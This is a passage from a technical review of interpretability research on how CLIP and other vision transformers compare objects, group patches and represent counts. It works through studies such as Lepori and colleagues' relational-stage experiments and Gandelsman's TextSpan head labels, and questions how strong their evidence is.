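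The 16 shapes and 16 colours give 256 possible objects. Each fits inside one patch of ViT-B/32 or exactly four patches of ViT-B/16. Lepori and colleagues trained six vision transformers, five pretrained on other data and one starting from random weights, on 6,400 pictures per task. The table shows percentage accuracy on new pictures, where guessing gives 50%. The middle column is for models trained on the simple drawings and then tested, without more training, on 1,024 realistic renderings of objects on a tabletop.

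| Earlier training | Two objects | Two objects, realistic | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3 | 93.9 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2, images without captions | 99.5 | 48.0 | 98.2 |
| ImageNet labels | 97.5 | 53.0 | 89.3 |
| DINO, an earlier version of DINOv2 | 95.6 | 50.9 | 87.7 |
| MAE, filling in hidden patches | 98.0 | 52.4 | 93.4 |
| None | 80.5 | 49.9 | 50.1 |

Only CLIP could still do the task on the realistic pictures. It also coped well with new combinations of familiar shapes and colours. When trained on only 32 of the 256 objects, CLIP's ViT-B/32 scored 98.3% on two pairs made from the remaining combinations. On entirely new shapes and colours it scored 86.2%, or 90.5% when trained on all 256 objects.

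To see how information moved inside the models, the team measured how much each attention head linked an object's patches to patches outside that object. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, heads in the first six layers mostly linked patches of the same object, which the team calls the perceptual stage. In the next, relational stage, heads linked one object to the other. These links were strongest in layer 6 on the simpler task and layer 5 on the harder one (numbering layers from 0), where links between the two pairs came next. After that, the objects' patches attended almost entirely to the background, which suggests that the encoder stores results there.

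Attention shows where information could travel but not what the network does with it, so the team also changed the internal states. They searched each patch's state for one part that holds only shape and another that holds only colour. Suppose a picture contains a red circle and a red square. Copying the shape part from a circle in another picture into the square's patches should change the answer from "different" to "same". This worked in the early layers, for shape and colour separately, but failed from layer 5 on.

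The comparison also worked, to a degree, on values that no real object had. The team replaced the colour parts of both objects' vectors with one invented colour, and CLIP's answer often changed to "same" when the invented colour was a sum or average of real ones. Random vectors didn't have this effect. The retrained encoder therefore doesn't just memorise pairs of objects, but its comparison only works on vectors that resemble those of real objects.

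From layer 5 onward, linear probes on the harder task could detect whether each pair matched. Adding the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair's representation reliably changed the model's answer at layer 5 but not in later layers. Huang and Chang likewise found for counting that a probe can detect a result in places where changing it no longer affects the model's answer.

These experiments support two of the steps that a circuit for relations would need, which are keeping an object's properties together with its patches and comparing objects. They don't test most of what makes counting and left-right relations hard. Because every object lined up with the patch grid, the encoder hardly had to work out which patches formed an object. "Same" is symmetric, so the model never had to represent which object came first, as it must for "a cube to the left of a sphere". There was nothing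 to count, because the number of objects never varied within a task. The models answered through a trained classifier, so their results didn't have to match any caption.

The new training also limits what can be concluded about CLIP from these results. The model without earlier training failed on the harder task, so CLIP's earlier training must have helped. It could have provided good features for shape and colour, with the new training adding the comparison. The paper's experiments with a model trained from scratch show that the stages can come from training. This model, trained on only 32 combinations, scored 76.5% on the simpler task. An extra loss that pushed it to separate shape from colour raised the score to 94.6%, and one that pushed its attention through the stages in order raised it to 93.9%. On the harder task, the model needed both losses to reach 94.1%.

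Lepori and colleagues leave identifying the exact attention heads and feed-forward networks behind each stage to future work, so they describe an order of processing rather than a circuit. DINOv2 also showed two stages on the realistic pictures but scored 48%, so having both stages doesn't guarantee that a model makes the comparison correctly.

### Which patches belong together

CLIP carries some information about which patches form an object, even without further training. Li and colleagues used a probe on CLIP's states to predict whether two patches belong to the same object. They used pairs because a patch is the smallest unit that a vision transformer processes, and a single patch can't show where an object ends. The probe did better than always answering "different", but a probe could succeed by recognising classes, since a patch that looks like dog and one that looks like chair must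 belong to different objects.

Singal separated these two sources. For two patches of the same object at distance $r$, the probability that the probe joins them follows a curve of the form

$$P(r)\approx P_\infty+A\,e^{-r/\xi}$$

$\xi$ is the distance over which the signal fades, and $P_\infty$ is a floor that it never falls below. The fading part has the same range for small and large objects, so it measures closeness more than objecthood. The floor reflects a weaker signal that follows the object's class. Singal found this pattern with three kinds of probe and two sets of photographs. The signal is about as strong in CLIP as in DINO models, and it is close to chance in MAE.

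Both parts would cause errors in a count. In the earlier voting scheme, a large apple covering eight patches should contribute $8\cdot\tfrac18=1$, but it contributes $8\cdot\tfrac14=2$ if its far ends look unrelated and the encoder splits it into two groups of four. The encoder is most likely to merge two apples into one when they are neighbours, because they are both close together and of the same class.

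Singal calls a causal test, such as changing the information about position, the clearest next step. Until someone runs one, it is unclear whether CLIP uses the grouping. Results for MAE are a reason for caution about linking this signal to relations. MAE's signal was near chance in Singal's tests, yet the MAE model in Lepori and colleagues' study learned to compare objects with 98% accuracy. The pictures in that study may have been too simple to need the signal, or the extra training may have created it.

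### Neurons that respond to several features

If CLIP groups patches into objects, it has to keep track of which colour and shape belong to each object. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, argue that CLIP fails to do this because single neurons respond to several features at once, which interpretability researchers call superposition. They made 500 pictures of one to five simple shapes, with 16 features in all (five shapes, six colours and five positions). For each of 24,576 neurons in the feed-forward networks of CLIP's ViT-L/14, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each feature occurred. A neuron's affinity for a feature is that feature's share of the total count.

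Some neurons were clearly selective. One in layer 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink, but not much to pictures showing only a triangle. This is reasonable evidence that some neurons respond to several features, although the pictures can't show what else such a neuron responds to in photographs.

The link between superposition and binding is much weaker. For each pair of features, the team computed a superposition score from the 1,000 most selective neurons and compared it with the distance between the two features in CLIP's image embeddings. Pairs with higher scores tended to lie closer together, and their pictures were more often nearest to the wrong feature's average. The paper calls this a "weak correlation" in its results, but its conclusion describes superposition as a "key bottleneck" for binding.

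The score doesn't measure what its name suggests. With $a^{(i)}_f$ for neuron $i$'s affinity for feature $f$, the published formula is

$$S(f_1,f_2)=\sum_i\frac{a^{(i)}_{f_1}+a^{(i)}_{f_2}}{\sum_j a^{(i)}_{f_j}}$$

A neuron's affinities add up to 1 by definition, so the denominator has no effect, and the score is just the total affinity for the first feature plus the total for the second. If one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares, their score for red and square is 2. Two neurons that each respond equally to red and squares also score 2. The score doesn't distinguish separate neurons from shared ones, so the correlation provides little evidence about superposition.

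Even a better score would leave the causal claim open, because the team changed nothing inside the model. Similar features could share neurons because CLIP represents them similarly, rather than the reverse. Assigning a picture to the wrong feature is also a recognition error, not a binding error. The paper does show maps of where CLIP responded to the prompt "a green square" in a picture with a red square and a green circle, and it responded to both shapes. An additive score would produce that map, but a model that binds might also highlight the two nearest matches when there is no green square.

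Shared neurons don't rule out binding. Earlier probes recovered each object's colour from CLIP's embeddings, so a later step can separate information that individual neurons mix.

### Heads that number phrases describe

The last parts of the encoder are easier to label because they contribute almost directly to the embedding space that images share with captions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this to describe attention heads in words in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. They studied OpenCLIP models, which counted better than chance in Kamath and colleagues' tests.

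Let $z_p$ be the state at position $p$ when head $h$ in layer $\ell$ reads it, $\alpha_p$ the attention weight that the class token gives that position, $W$ the head's own matrix and $P$ the final projection. Ignoring normalisation, the head's direct contribution to the image embedding is

$$c_{\ell,h}=\sum_p \alpha_p\,P\,W\,z_p$$

The embedding is the sum of these vectors from all heads, plus the feed-forward outputs and the starting class token. To see which direct contributions mattered, the team replaced them with their averages over ImageNet pictures. Replacing those of all the feed-forward networks lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing those of the attention layers before the last four also made little difference. However, ImageNet tests recognition, and a part that matters little for recognizing a dog could still carry information about how many dogs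 are in the picture.

A procedure called TextSpan labels each of the 64 heads in ViT-L/14's last four layers:

1. Record the head's contribution for many pictures.
2. Compare the contributions with the embeddings of 3,498 short descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT, and pick the description along which they vary most from picture to picture.
3. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions.
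4. Repeat to get the next description.

The model still reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet when 60 descriptions per head replaced the heads' full outputs and averages replaced everything else. The table shows some of the top descriptions for five heads, with the paper's label for each head that has one. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 23 is the last.

| Head | Label | Some of its top descriptions |
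|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colors | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Layer 22, head 2 | Locations | "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" |
| Layer 20, head 4 | none | "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with a trio of friends", "A photo of an adult" |

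The "Locations" head describes the kind of place a photograph shows, not where objects are in it, so it doesn't help distinguish left from right. An experiment on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background can mislead a model about the bird, supports the labels for places. Replacing the direct contributions of the heads for places with their averages raised accuracy on the worst group of pictures from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads reached 57.7% at best across five random choices.

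The evidence for the "Counting" head is weaker. It is the descriptions, plus pictures that produce similar outputs from the head. In the paper's example, the nearest pictures to one photograph all showed two objects. The main experiments don't remove this head or measure how well its output separates three objects from four.

The head's descriptions could also reflect something simpler than counting. If its output only separated pictures of one subject from pictures of a group, it would still vary along the directions for "six subjects" and "four people", and TextSpan would label the head with whichever description matched the larger variation. The list also includes "the number 3", so printed numerals may drive part of the output. The descriptions repeatedly mention people, so the head could be responding to crowds.

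The controlled pictures of two and three apples described earlier would allow a direct test. Let $c(x)$ be the head's contribution for picture $x$, and let $k=\hat g(y_3)-\hat g(y_2)$ be the difference between the captions for three apples and two. Apart from small changes in the length of the embeddings, the head's share of the effect of the third apple is

$$\frac{\big(c(x_3)-c(x_2)\big)^\top k}{\big(f(x_3)-f(x_2)\big)^\top k}$$

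The parts' shares add up to 1. A share near zero would mean the label has little to do with telling two from three. A share that stayed large across sizes and layouts would show that the head passes the number to the embedding.

Even then, the head might only be copying the total. It is in the last layer, and any of the 23 earlier layers could have computed the number. Splitting the head's contribution by position would help show whether it adds up one mark per apple or copies a finished total. If it adds up marks, the useful terms should come from the apples' patches, but a finished total could come from any position. A counting circuit would also have to include the steps that group the patches and mark each apple once, and the decomposition leaves out all such indirect effects.

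Joseph changed the prediction of an ordinary vision transformer, trained on ImageNet's labels, from tabby cat to Border collie by copying one head's output at the class token from another run. This was a single intervention, and she listed two questions as open, whether the head does the same for other pictures with cats and dogs and what the full circuit is. Several heads in the same kind of model followed the geometry of the grid, including one that picked out corners and one that picked out edges. Such heads make the earlier scheme for comparing left with right a little more plausible.

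### Position as a pointer

According to *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), models that answer in words seem to use an object's position in the picture to bind its features together, whatever those features are. This resembles a theory from psychology in which people track objects with visual pointers that carry no description of the object.

Given a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere and the question "What colour is the cube?", a model with such pointers could find the cube's place and then read the colour stored for that place. The place itself encodes neither "red" nor "cube", so the same procedure works for a pair of features that the model has never seen together. CLIP's embeddings seem to lack this kind of general rule.

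CLIP's image encoder could use the same pointers internally, but it has no question to start the search for the cube, so it would have to look up every object's features in advance and write them into one vector. The caption "a red cube and a blue sphere" doesn't include the objects' locations, so the text encoder has nothing to match against a pointer. The image encoder would need to represent that red and cube are in the same place, in a form that doesn't depend on where that place is.

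The circuits that *Counting Circuits* reports in such models don't apply directly to CLIP either, because CLIP has no later stage that could use the patch vectors while producing an answer.

### Circuits in CLIP without further training

None of these studies identifies a circuit for counting or relations in CLIP as originally trained. The closest finding is the labeled head associated with number phrases, but its role in counting has not been tested.

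Broader overviews suggest that researchers have mostly studied simpler properties and other models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* notes that descriptions of internal states in words have mostly covered simple concepts such as colour and location, and that interventions that trace causes are still relatively rare in multimodal models. Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, list earlier work on reasoning by method, and the only tasks they mark as involving vision are ones that researchers studied by observing a model's states. They plan, among other things, to compare the circuits a model uses when it succeeds at a kind of reasoning with those it uses when it fails, but the paper is a proposal with no results yet.

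Researchers have tested CLIP's text encoder more directly. According to the survey, Quantmeyer and colleagues (2024) combined causal tracing with a decomposition like Gandelsman's to find heads that process negation, so these methods do work on CLIP. Such heads don't guarantee that a model handles negation well, though, since the OpenCLIP models that Kamath and colleagues tested scored near or below chance on it. Similarly, a model could have a head for number and still pick the wrong caption.
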